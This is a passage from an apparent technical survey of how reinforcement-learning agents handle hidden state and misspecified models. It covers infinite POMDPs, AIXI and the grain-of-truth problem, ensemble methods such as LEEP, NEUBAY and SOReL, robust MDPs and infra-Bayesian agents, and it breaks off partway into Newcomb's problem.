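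Another test used three doors, with a reward of 10 behind one and tigers that carried a penalty of 100 behind the others. For the first 750 steps, the reward was never behind the third door, and the agent learned not to open it. The experimenters then let the reward appear behind any of the three. The agent's rewards dipped but recovered as it added states to its model. A learner with a fixed number of states could not have represented this change unless its designer had foreseen it.

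Doshi-Velez and colleagues compared the infinite POMDP with other methods on 12 standard problems with 2 to 896 hidden states, running ten trials of 7,500 steps on each. It did as well as or better than a Bayesian learner that knew the true number of states. Giving that learner ten times the true number, as a cautious designer might, made its results less consistent. A learner that kept only one well-fitting model did worse, and on the tiger problem it got stuck in a policy of never opening a door. Methods that looked for patterns in the history learned more slowly.

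All the methods did poorly on the largest problems. The infinite POMDP often used fewer states than the true number, which made it faster than the Bayesian learner that was given the true number. But even small problems took hundreds of steps to learn, and the method repeatedly had to draw a new set of ten models from the posterior. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that an agent learns the tiger problem much faster if it is told that only the accuracy of listening is uncertain. An agent with a broad model class needs more data because it has to learn structure that a narrower, correct class would already include.

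The models sampled from the posterior also tended to agree. On two of the problems, the experimenters tried six ways of choosing actions, ranging from acting on the average over models to planning for future information, and which one they used made little difference. Every method took the action with the highest average value 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Either the posterior was narrow or the sampling procedure kept finding similar models.

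Finally, the inferred states need not correspond to real things. For the device, a model with a hidden charge and a model that remembers the previous action make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. A posterior can provide strong evidence that the past matters, but it may not reveal what the hidden variable physically is.

### Every computable environment

The broadest classes contain every environment that a computer program could simulate. Ross and colleagues cite AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, whose prior covers all such environments and favours simple ones. An environment is simpler if it has lower Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces its behaviour.

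Let $w(\nu)$ be the prior weight of environment $\nu$, and let $\mu$ be the true environment. The mixture's probability for observations and rewards $e_{1:t}$, given the agent's actions $a_{1:t}$, is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})\ \ge\ w(\mu)\,\mu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$$

Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log-likelihood never falls more than $\log(1/w(\mu))$ below that of the true environment. If the shortest program for the true environment is 1,000 bits long and the environment's weight is $2^{-1000}$, the total shortfall is at most about 693, however long the agent runs. The bound covers any computable hidden state, including the charge and the blocks of 1s. But it applies only to predictions along the path the agent takes, so an agent that never waits can predict its observations perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen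 if it waited.

The mixture is also impossible to compute exactly. An agent that uses the whole mixture is computationally more powerful than any environment in the class, so a world that contains another such agent falls outside the class.

### Agents that model each other

Game theorists had already met this difficulty. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that play in a repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone, if each player acts optimally given its beliefs and has a prior that gives positive probability to the others' actual policies. Such a prior contains a "grain of truth". The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

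*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until someone defects, and will defect ever after. The best response to this belief is a policy of the same kind, so the class of such policies contains it. If tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the best response may no longer be in the class.

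Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability. The program may itself query the oracle, so it could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

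The set of policies that programs can compute with such an oracle includes all ordinary computable policies and the optimal policies for a wide range of priors over the set itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the corresponding result for environments that programs can compute with the oracle: a Bayesian agent with a suitable prior over these environments has a grain of truth even if its own environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

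This makes the class realisable in a case where that had seemed impossible, but Leike and colleagues describe their results as purely theoretical. A program can approximate the oracle with answers that eventually converge, but nobody can tell how close the current answer is.

A grain of truth also does not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.95 per step, and an agent has never tried a lever that would give 1 per step forever. The agent assigns 90% probability to this true model and 10% to a model in which pulling the lever once destroys all future reward. The expected reward from pulling is 0.9 per step, so the agent never pulls the lever, never learns which model is true, and forever gets 0.05 less per step than it could. Posterior sampling would soon pull the lever, but it would also do so if pulling really did destroy all future reward.

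Leike and colleagues use this willingness to explore to prove that agents using posterior sampling approach a Nash equilibrium even in unknown computable environments. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that this did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned Bayes-optimal players. They give a proof for those players in known repeated games, but still need posterior sampling when the game is unknown. In either case, the equilibrium can be a bad one, and the players in the prisoner's dilemma example may end up defecting forever.

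### Memory without a posterior

Many reinforcement learners handle hidden state without an explicit posterior. A recurrent neural network, for example, carries numbers from one step to the next, and training adjusts both what it stores and how it acts. On the device, such a network would only have to learn to store its last action. The designer doesn't have to list the possible hidden states or choose a prior, though the network's size and training still limit what it can remember. The network also needs varied experience, since one trained only on repeated pushes has no data on what waiting does.

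Katt and colleagues compared BADDr with DPFRL, a non-Bayesian neural method designed for hidden state. The two eventually performed similarly, but DPFRL needed 40 to 1,200 times as many episodes. On the tiger problem, DPFRL began by opening doors at random, with an average return of about −40. Part of BADDr's advantage came from information its designers supplied, including the reward function, the possible hidden states and a prior from approximate simulators. The comparison therefore shows more about how much a roughly correct prior helps than about how much Bayes' rule adds by itself. It also used problems whose hidden states the designers could list, and an explicit posterior has its greatest advantage on such problems.

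## What have experiments with posteriors over learned models shown?

For harder tasks, such as controlling a walking robot or playing a game from images, researchers usually approximate the posterior with an ensemble of neural networks.

Most of these experiments test how posteriors handle missing data. The networks can represent the true environment fairly well, but the training data cover only part of it. More data would therefore help, but would not if the model class were wrong.

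### Maps the agent cannot read

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can follow each zoo's map to the otters' enclosure, or it can peek through windows, and peeking works 95% of the time. The robot learns to read every training map correctly, so following the map is the best policy in every training zoo. But if it can read only 90% of new maps, it would do better in new zoos by peeking.

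The map gives the robot the full state, but because its training was limited, the robot is unsure how to interpret a new map. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP because the identity of the true environment acts as a hidden state, as in Bayes-adaptive planning.

One experiment used a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name its category, out of ten. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or 20 steps have passed. When the first guess of an agent trained by deep Q-learning on 10,000 pictures was wrong, the agent repeated it on every step. In an MDP the best action depends only on the state, which here is the picture, and the picture stays the same after a wrong guess.

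Two simple variants did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the categories in order from most to least likely. If the first guess is wrong for 10% of new pictures, repeating it gives an average penalty of 2 per picture, and guessing at random afterwards gives about 0.9. Trying the categories in order gives little more than 0.1 if the second guess is usually right.

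An agent without memory can't rule out categories it has already guessed, so it has to randomise, as with the hidden charge. Ghosh and colleagues show that, with no time limit or discounting, it should guess each category in proportion to the square root of that category's probability. If two categories have probabilities of 80% and 20%, it should guess the more likely one two thirds of the time. It then makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.2 for an agent that remembers its guesses.

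Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is no substitute for a posterior over models. Suppose a goal is at either the far left or the far right of a tree with 20 levels of forks. An agent that picks a side at random and keeps going that way reaches the goal on half its attempts. If it also turns the wrong way with probability 0.1 at each later fork, it reaches the goal on only about 7%.

For larger problems, Ghosh and colleagues built LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each one for straying too far from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. It therefore strongly favors one action when the four agree on it, and spreads probability over several actions when they disagree.

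The experiments compared LEEP with PPO, a standard learning method, on four video games from the Procgen benchmark, which generates new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels of each game, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of the maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than acting at random, but LEEP avoided this.

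An ensemble without the agreement penalty beat PPO in the maze game but did worse than LEEP. Averaging the four policies worked worse than taking the highest probability for each action. The gains therefore depend partly on design choices that do not follow from Bayes' rule. The experiment tests the effect of missing data, since the training and test levels come from the same generator. The theory behind it also assumes that the true environment is drawn from the prior.

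### An arm that nobody has pulled

Most offline methods guard against missing data by staying close to the data they have. They subtract a penalty from the predicted reward where the models disagree, or they plan only a few steps ahead. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) tested NEUBAY, an agent that maximises its average return over an ensemble of models without such a penalty.

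The first illustration of the idea uses two slot-machine arms and 100 pulls. The first arm pays out half the time, and the recorded data contain only pulls of that arm. The ensemble's predictions varied about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. With a large enough penalty for disagreement among the predictions, the agent always pulled the first arm. Without a penalty, it tried the second arm briefly and then settled on whichever arm seemed better.

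The cautious agent did slightly better when the second arm was worse, because it wasted no pulls on it, but much worse when the second arm was better. If that arm pays out 90% of the time, the cautious agent still wins only about 50 times.

The reward models assumed bell-shaped noise, although the actual rewards were 0 or 1. The models were therefore misspecified, but this did no harm because the best choice depends only on average rewards, which the models could represent. The difficulty was that the agent had no data on the second arm, so the spread of predictions for it had to come from how the networks were initialised and how they generalised. If they had all predicted a low reward, the agent would have had no reason to try that arm.

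### Why long imagined episodes can help

For robot control, NEUBAY trains 100 networks on the recorded data and weights them equally. It then draws one network at a time to simulate a continuation of a recorded episode. It keeps the same network until the simulation ends, so a policy with memory can learn from the early steps which network is producing the simulation. The policy trains on a mixture of real and simulated experience.

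Longer imagined episodes normally let model errors compound. But short ones have a different problem, which a penalty would otherwise hide. After $H$ imagined steps, the learner has to estimate the rest of the return, so its training target is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^H Q(\hat h_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H})$$

where $\hat r$ is an imagined reward and $Q$ is the estimated value of continuing from the imagined history $\hat h$ with action $\hat a$. The policy seeks out actions with high estimated values, which are often overestimates. If $Q$ is 100 too high and the discount is 0.99, the target is about 95 too high after 5 steps, 37 after 100 and 0.7 after 500. An inflated target also inflates the next estimate of $Q$, so the error can feed on itself.

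Long episodes thus replace errors in the value estimate with errors in the model. To limit model errors, NEUBAY ends an imagined episode when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. It also normalises the signals inside each network, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. In one running task, without this normalisation, predictions blew up after about ten steps.

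Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from simulated robots, including running robots (locomotion), a robotic hand (Adroit) and a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze). On most tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the imagined episodes lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Scores are on a scale where 0 is roughly the level of a random policy and 100 that of an expert.

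| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison is with the best model-based method. NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It never had the best average across a whole benchmark, so the results show that an agent can do well without a penalty, but not that penalties are obsolete.

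The method was among the best on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of 7 from better policies with moderately varied behaviour. On datasets with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15.

Ni and colleagues also changed one part of NEUBAY at a time. The Adroit and AntMaze averages below leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit | AntMaze |
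|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 5 networks instead of 100 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| Much earlier stopping | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| Moderate penalty | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| Heavy penalty | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| Policy without memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

Outside AntMaze, the most damaging change to NEUBAY was stopping imagined episodes earlier. Removing the policy's memory made little difference to the running robots, although memory was essential in the mazes. The result for the running robots is surprising, because an agent that plans with a posterior needs memory to work out which model it is in. On those tasks, NEUBAY's success seems to come more from long imagined episodes and training on many models than from learning after deployment.

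Penalties still helped on some datasets. A penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on a dataset from a hopping robot, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on one from a robotic hand, but the two datasets needed penalties of different sizes. Ni and colleagues recommend reintroducing penalties where safety is critical.

For all these scores, Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by testing the resulting policies in the true environment. This is common practice, and the competing methods are tuned this way too, but it would be impossible with only the recorded data. The experiments also mostly test how well the methods cope with missing data, and do not deliberately hide a relevant variable or give the networks equations of the wrong form.

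### Forecasting returns before deployment

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* addresses the tuning problem with two methods, SOReL and TOReL. SOReL trains an ensemble of models on recorded data, then trains a policy on models drawn from the ensemble. It predicts the policy's performance by running the policy in the ensemble's models and taking the median return.

The paper connects the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy to what it calls the posterior information loss, $\mathcal I^\pi$. This is the KL divergence of a model from the truth, averaged over the posterior and over the states and actions that policy $\pi$ reaches. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the regret is at most

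$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\sup_\pi\sqrt{1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal I^\pi}{1-\gamma}\right)}$$

where the supremum picks out the policy with the largest loss. If some setting of the parameters matches the true dynamics, and certain other conditions hold, this bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ data points. The paper calls the need for a matching setting its strictest assumption.

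The bound above holds without that assumption, but in a misspecified class it never reaches zero, because the information loss cannot fall below the divergence of the best-fit model. With a discount of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, the largest possible regret is 100, and the bound is below that only if the information loss is below about 0.003. The lowest possible divergence for the altered chain with even visits is 0.106, which gives a bound of almost 200.

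The paper also extends its convergence result to misspecified classes and imperfectly trained policies. It cautions that bounds of the form $C/\sqrt N+m$, where $m$ does not shrink with more data, depend on constants that are unknown in practice.

SOReL's forecasts were much better than this bound might suggest. The researchers tested it on five simulated tasks, using datasets they had collected to cover a wide range of behaviour. They compared its forecasts with those of fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from recorded data without an ensemble of models. For a running robot, the average error in the forecast return was 120 for SOReL and 470 for fitted Q-evaluation. For a hopping robot, the errors were 70 and 550.

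These figures are for policies with their memory switched off, because fitted Q-evaluation cannot handle memory. The figure for the running robot covers only the datasets on which SOReL passed its own reliability check. The forecasts were of return, not regret. Forecasting regret would also require knowing the optimal policy's return.

The reliability check splits the information loss into two parts. For models that predict a normal distribution over outcomes, these are the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction and the variance among its members, both scaled by the noise. If the error is much larger than the variance and does not shrink with more data, the paper calls the posterior "confident but biased". SOReL adjusts the models and the ensemble until the two parts are about equal. On small datasets from the running robot, the two parts did not match, which correctly indicated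 that the forecasts were unreliable.

TOReL uses the same forecasts to choose settings for other offline methods. Inaccurate forecasts can still serve this purpose if they tend to rank better settings higher. The forecasts had a strong, statistically significant correlation with actual returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. A method that tuned its settings by trial in the real environment needed 5,000 to 36,000 extra steps to match TOReL on four tasks, and it did not catch up within the experiment on a fifth.

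### A posterior written in words

A language model can also keep a rough posterior as text. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) implements posterior sampling with three language models. The first reads a description of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty and writes one plausible version of the environment. The second acts as if that version were true. The third revises the description after the episode.

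In Wordle, where a player has to find a hidden five-letter word, the sampled version of the environment is a candidate word. A designer can influence how the agent tracks its uncertainty. For example, describing the prior on transitions as a Dirichlet distribution encouraged the language models to keep counts, as an ordinary Bayesian learner would.

Arumugam and Griffiths found that this agent could explore considerably better than earlier language agents on tasks that require careful exploration. In one environment with random transitions, its regret kept growing at a steady rate with GPT-4o, but was about as low as that of ordinary posterior sampling with o1-mini. The agent still did worse in larger environments of this kind, because the language models planned poorly when outcomes were random. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may plan much better.

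*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes a related agent that can deliberately give up immediate reward to gain information. Language models estimate each action's expected regret and how much the agent would learn from it, and a standard optimisation balances the two. In a version of Wordle with digits, this agent tested all the unknown digits before trying to order them. The posterior-sampling agent was less efficient because it kept trying to guess the whole code, much as it would never look behind the two doors. Liu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a single game.

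Wordle does not test misspecification, because the hidden word is always one the agent could consider. Arumugam and Griffiths also assume that the prior includes the true environment. A description in words could in principle add an explanation the designer had not listed, such as a broken sensor. But such a description is not a true Bayesian posterior, so guarantees for posterior sampling do not automatically apply to it.

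### When every network makes the same mistake

Ensembles measure uncertainty by disagreement, so they cannot detect an error that all their members share. Suppose each of $N$ networks makes the same error $b$ plus an independent error with variance $v$. The expected squared error of their average prediction is then

$$b^2+\frac{v}{N}$$

Adding networks reduces only the second term. Ni and colleagues note that an ensemble approximates a posterior well only if its members are diverse. Increasing the ensemble from 5 networks to 100 improved NEUBAY's scores, but networks with the same design, inputs and data can still share errors, however many there are.

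Suppose 100 models of the altered chain each assume one slip probability for all five states, and each trains on its own random resample of 10,000 steps spread evenly across the states. Their estimates will cluster around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.004. In the fourth state, where the true slip probability is 0.6, every model is off by about 0.4, roughly 100 times that standard deviation. Their disagreement is also the same in every state, so NEUBAY's stopping rule would never trigger, and a penalty for disagreement would not single out the fourth state.

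SOReL's check could detect this error, because it compares predictions with recorded outcomes. The average squared error in the slip probability is about 0.04, while the variance among the models is only 0.000016. But the check can measure errors only where there are data, and networks may also make the same mistake where there are none.

The check can miss hidden state even with plenty of data. In the device with the hidden charge, suppose the recorded actions are random and every network receives only the current observation and action. All the networks learn to predict that a push pays half the time, which matches the average in the data, so the payoffs appear to be random. If some of the networks also received the previous action, they would predict that a push pays after a wait but not after another push, and the ensemble would disagree.

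## Is it safer to plan for the worst model than to average over models?

An agent that averages over its posterior will accept a small chance of a very bad outcome if the likely outcomes are good enough. Suppose three models are still plausible, and the agent must choose between two actions.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | | |
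| Payoff of action A | 10 | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| Payoff of action B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging picks A, and planning for the worst model picks B. If the posterior is right, choosing B lowers expected reward by 5 units. A is better on average as long as the chance of model 3 is below about 27%, so B is better only if the posterior understates that chance by a factor of nearly three. The worst-case rule does not use these probabilities, so it would pick B even if model 3 had a probability of one in a million.

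### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP applies the worst-case rule to a sequence of decisions. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal P$ of possible transition probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J(\pi,P)$$

where $J(\pi,P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if the transition probabilities are $P$. This is like a game in which an imaginary adversary sees the policy and then picks the worst model for it.

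The shape of the set determines how hard the problem is, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains. It is manageable if the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the transition probabilities out of each state independently of its choices for other states. If the set is also closed and convex (it contains every mixture of its members), the best guaranteed value satisfies

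$$V(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

This is the usual equation for optimal values with a minimum added. Each time the right-hand side is applied to a guess at $V$, the error is multiplied by at most $\gamma$, so standard planning methods still work. The agent may have to choose its actions at random, which an ordinary MDP never requires.

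Without rectangularity, even finding the worst model for one fixed policy can be NP-hard. One proof uses a network of states in which only the starting state gives a reward. The adversary does the most damage with a tour that visits every other state once before returning to the start. Finding the worst model would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem and is known to be NP-hard.

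In the chain task, the learner assumes the same slip probability in every state, so its set of models is not rectangular. To make the set rectangular, the designer must let each state have its own slip probability, say anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The best robust policy is then to always advance, which guarantees a long-run reward of about 0.30 per step. This policy earns 0.49 per step on the altered chain, even though that chain lies outside the set because its fourth state has a slip probability of 0.6.

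If the designer widens the range to between 0.1 and 0.6, the set includes the altered chain. But it also includes a chain in which every slip probability is 0.5, so actions make no difference and every policy earns about 0.16. A robust agent therefore tosses a coin in every state, which guarantees this amount whatever the slip probabilities are. This is a third of what the agent earned on the altered chain when the set excluded that chain.

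Sets of this kind can also remove the benefit of learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. If the set contains only two models, which differ in which action is rewarded, the agent can try an action at random, see the result and choose correctly from then on. At a discount of 0.99, this guarantees a return of 49.3, compared with 24.9 for the best policy without memory. If the set also contains every model between those two, the adversary can pick one in which both actions succeed half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, and the guarantee falls to 24.9. Grand-Clément proves that for any closed, convex, rectangular set, some policy without memory achieves the best guarantee.

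### Between the average and the worst case

A softer rule lets the adversary choose any probabilities $p$ for the models, but charges it for departing from the posterior $b$. If action $a$ pays $u_k(a)$ under model $M_k$, its value is

$$U(a)=\min_p\Big\{\sum_k p_k\,u_k(a)+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b)\Big\}=-\kappa\log\sum_k b_k\,e^{-u_k(a)/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the penalty. The adversary's best choice multiplies each posterior probability by $e^{-u_k(a)/\kappa}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

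With a penalty of 50, the adversary raises the probability of model 3 from 10% to 17%, and action A is worth about 6.0. With a penalty of 5, it raises the probability to 98%, and A is worth −8.6. B is worth 2 in both cases, so the agent chooses A when the penalty is above about 13.7 and B when it is below. A very large penalty gives the same result as averaging over the models, and a penalty close to zero gives the same result as planning for the worst one. An agent that trusts its posterior but has the kind of risk aversion expressed by the right-hand formula would make the same choices.

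Hansen and Sargent (2001) brought this approach into macroeconomics, where a central bank may suspect that its model of the economy is wrong. Their decision-maker has a single benchmark model and guards against alternatives close to it in KL divergence.

An agent with several models can doubt either the weights it gives them or the models' own predictions. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, treat these doubts separately. The calculation above concerns the weights. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, keeps the posterior weights and lets the adversary distort each model's predictions:

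$$\sum_k b_k\min_P\Big\{\mathbb E_P[u]+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_k)\Big\}$$

In the table, each model predicts the payoff of A with certainty, so any other prediction has an infinite KL divergence from it. The adversary therefore can't change anything, and A is still worth 7 at any penalty, so the result can depend more on what the agent doubts than on how much it doubts.

Lanzani uses a simple bet to show why an agent should have such doubts. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. It can bet 1 on either side or stay out. Its posterior settles on 0.4, which is closer to the truth in KL divergence, so it bets on tails and loses 0.2 per flip on average. If it used the rule above with a penalty below about 2.5, it would stay out. But with the same fixed penalty, it would also stay out if the 0.4 model were true, even though betting on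 tails would then be profitable.

Lanzani solves this by making the penalty depend on how well the models have fitted the data. The agent measures the gap in average log-likelihood between its best model and the best distribution in a much broader set, then sets the penalty to a constant $c$ divided by that gap. In the coin example the gap approaches 0.081 per flip, so the agent stays out if $c$ is below 0.2. If one of its models is true, the gap shrinks towards zero, the penalty grows without limit, and the agent's behavior approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian.

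With a suitable $c$, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least close to what it could have guaranteed without any model, and close to optimal if the model class is nearly right. Lanzani shows that in some problems, rules under which the agent becomes worried much faster or much more slowly cannot provide both guarantees. But the right $c$ depends on the problem, and the proof assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. That assumption fails for the two pricing firms, because the price they charged determined which model fitted better.

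If an agent's concern about misspecification depends on how well its models fit the data, it can also cycle between cautious and bold actions. While a cautious action gives results that the models explain well, the agent's concern fades and it tries something bolder. If the models explain the results of the bolder action badly, the agent becomes cautious again. Lanzani uses this mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy.

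### Sets built from a posterior

A designer who wants a guarantee can use a posterior to decide which models belong in the set to plan against. For each state and action, *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) builds the smallest region around the posterior's average transition probabilities that contains enough of the posterior. If the regions jointly contain the true model with 95% probability, the policy earns at least its calculated worst-case value with at least that probability.

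Such regions have to be very wide in large problems. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that building a separate region for each state and action is impractical when there are many of both. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, each region must contain 99.9995% of its posterior to keep the total chance of failure below 5%.

These regions also protect every possible policy at once, although the agent will follow only one. Petrik and Russell therefore propose smaller sets that protect only that policy. They tested both kinds on a single decision with five possible next states and a target failure rate of 5%. The wide regions never failed, so they were larger than necessary, while the smaller sets failed about 5% of the time. In two full MDPs, neither kind failed, so even the smaller sets were too cautious.

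In the single-decision test, the true model came from the learner's own prior. A misspecified posterior can produce a set of models that is narrow and wrong. For example, with evenly spread data from the altered chain, the posterior narrows around a slip probability of 0.2, so planning for the worst model in the set is almost the same as planning with the average one.

The designer could enlarge the set until it includes the true distribution, but this can make the agent too cautious. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) gives an example in which outliers make up 20% of the data and pull the posterior away from the true distribution. The true distribution has a KL divergence of 0.38 from the posterior's prediction, while another distribution, with a mean that is far too high, has a divergence of only 0.18. Any set of this type that is large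 enough to include the true distribution also includes the other one, which the agent then has to guard against.

Their remedy starts with a posterior over the data-generating process that does not assume any model is correct. For each draw from this posterior, they find the closest model using a distance that outliers affect less than KL divergence. They tested the method on deciding how much stock to order when demand has two peaks but the model allows only one. The ordinary posterior settled between the peaks, and sets built from it led to higher costs than the new method. A worst-case method that used the raw data without any model did about as well as the new one, and better with five products. When there were no outliers and the model was correct, sets built from the ordinary posterior did best. The tests all involved single decisions, so they do not show how errors would build up over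 a long plan.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, combines averaging with worst-case planning. The agent averages over uncertainty that it can describe with probabilities, and plans for the worst case over Knightian uncertainty, where it has no basis for assigning probabilities.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple agent of this type. Its belief is a set of weighted measures with offsets. Each consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a weight $w\ge0$ and an offset $b\ge0$. If $f$ gives the return of each history, the value of a policy is the lowest value of

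$$w\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b$$

over the set. With a single distribution, a weight of 1 and no offset, this is an ordinary expected return.

The offset keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. Suppose a light will turn red or green. If it turns red, the agent receives 10. If it turns green, the agent chooses between a gamble and a safe payment. The agent has two models but no probabilities for them.

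| | Chance of green | Gamble pays | Safe payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.9 | 6 | 4 |
| Model Y | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |

Before the light comes on, planning to gamble is worth 6.4 under X and 9 under Y, so it guarantees 6.4. Planning to take the safe payment guarantees only 4.6. But if the light turns green and the agent then plans for the worst case of what is left, the gamble guarantees 0 and the safe payment 4, so the agent would abandon its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

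The infra-Bayesian update avoids this. When the agent observes an event, each measure keeps only the histories in which that event happens. The expected return from all the other histories moves into the offset:

$$(w\mu,\;b)\;\longmapsto\;\big(w\mu L,\;\;b+w\,\mathbb E_\mu[(1-L)f]\big)$$

Here $L$ is 1 for histories consistent with the observation and 0 for the rest. After a green light, model X has a weight of 0.9 and an offset of 1, while Y has a weight of 0.1 and an offset of 9. The worst-case value is therefore still 6.4 for the gamble and 4.6 for the safe payment. A final rescaling does not change which option is better. With a single measure, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

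To stay consistent, the agent has to count reward it can no longer get. The offset of 9 for model Y is reward it would have received if the light had turned red. Under Y the gamble now gives no reward, but the agent takes it anyway. Someone who cared only about what can still happen would decline it.

Aryal and colleagues first tested their agent on two slot-machine arms. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, even in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent that was certain of the wrong values could pull the first arm and average as little as 0.3. But a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed values would also choose the second arm, so this test mainly shows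 how much a Bayesian agent depends on its prior.

In the second, harder test, one arm paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in a "risky" world the better arm could also cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward.

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
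|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. Posterior sampling hardly improved the results of the agent with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent with the right prior, because the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better arm for almost the entire run.

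The regret figures imply that each pull of a trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe, or an average loss of 10. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would therefore avoid that arm if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%. The experiment shows an advantage only over a badly overconfident Bayesian agent. That agent's candidate models included both worlds, so its prior was wrong but its model class was not misspecified.

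### Environments that respond to the policy

Infra-Bayesianism is also meant to handle environments that respond to the agent's policy itself, like the opponent who reads the penalty taker's code. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. In the version that Aryal and colleagues used, the agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing \$1. The opaque box contains \$10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

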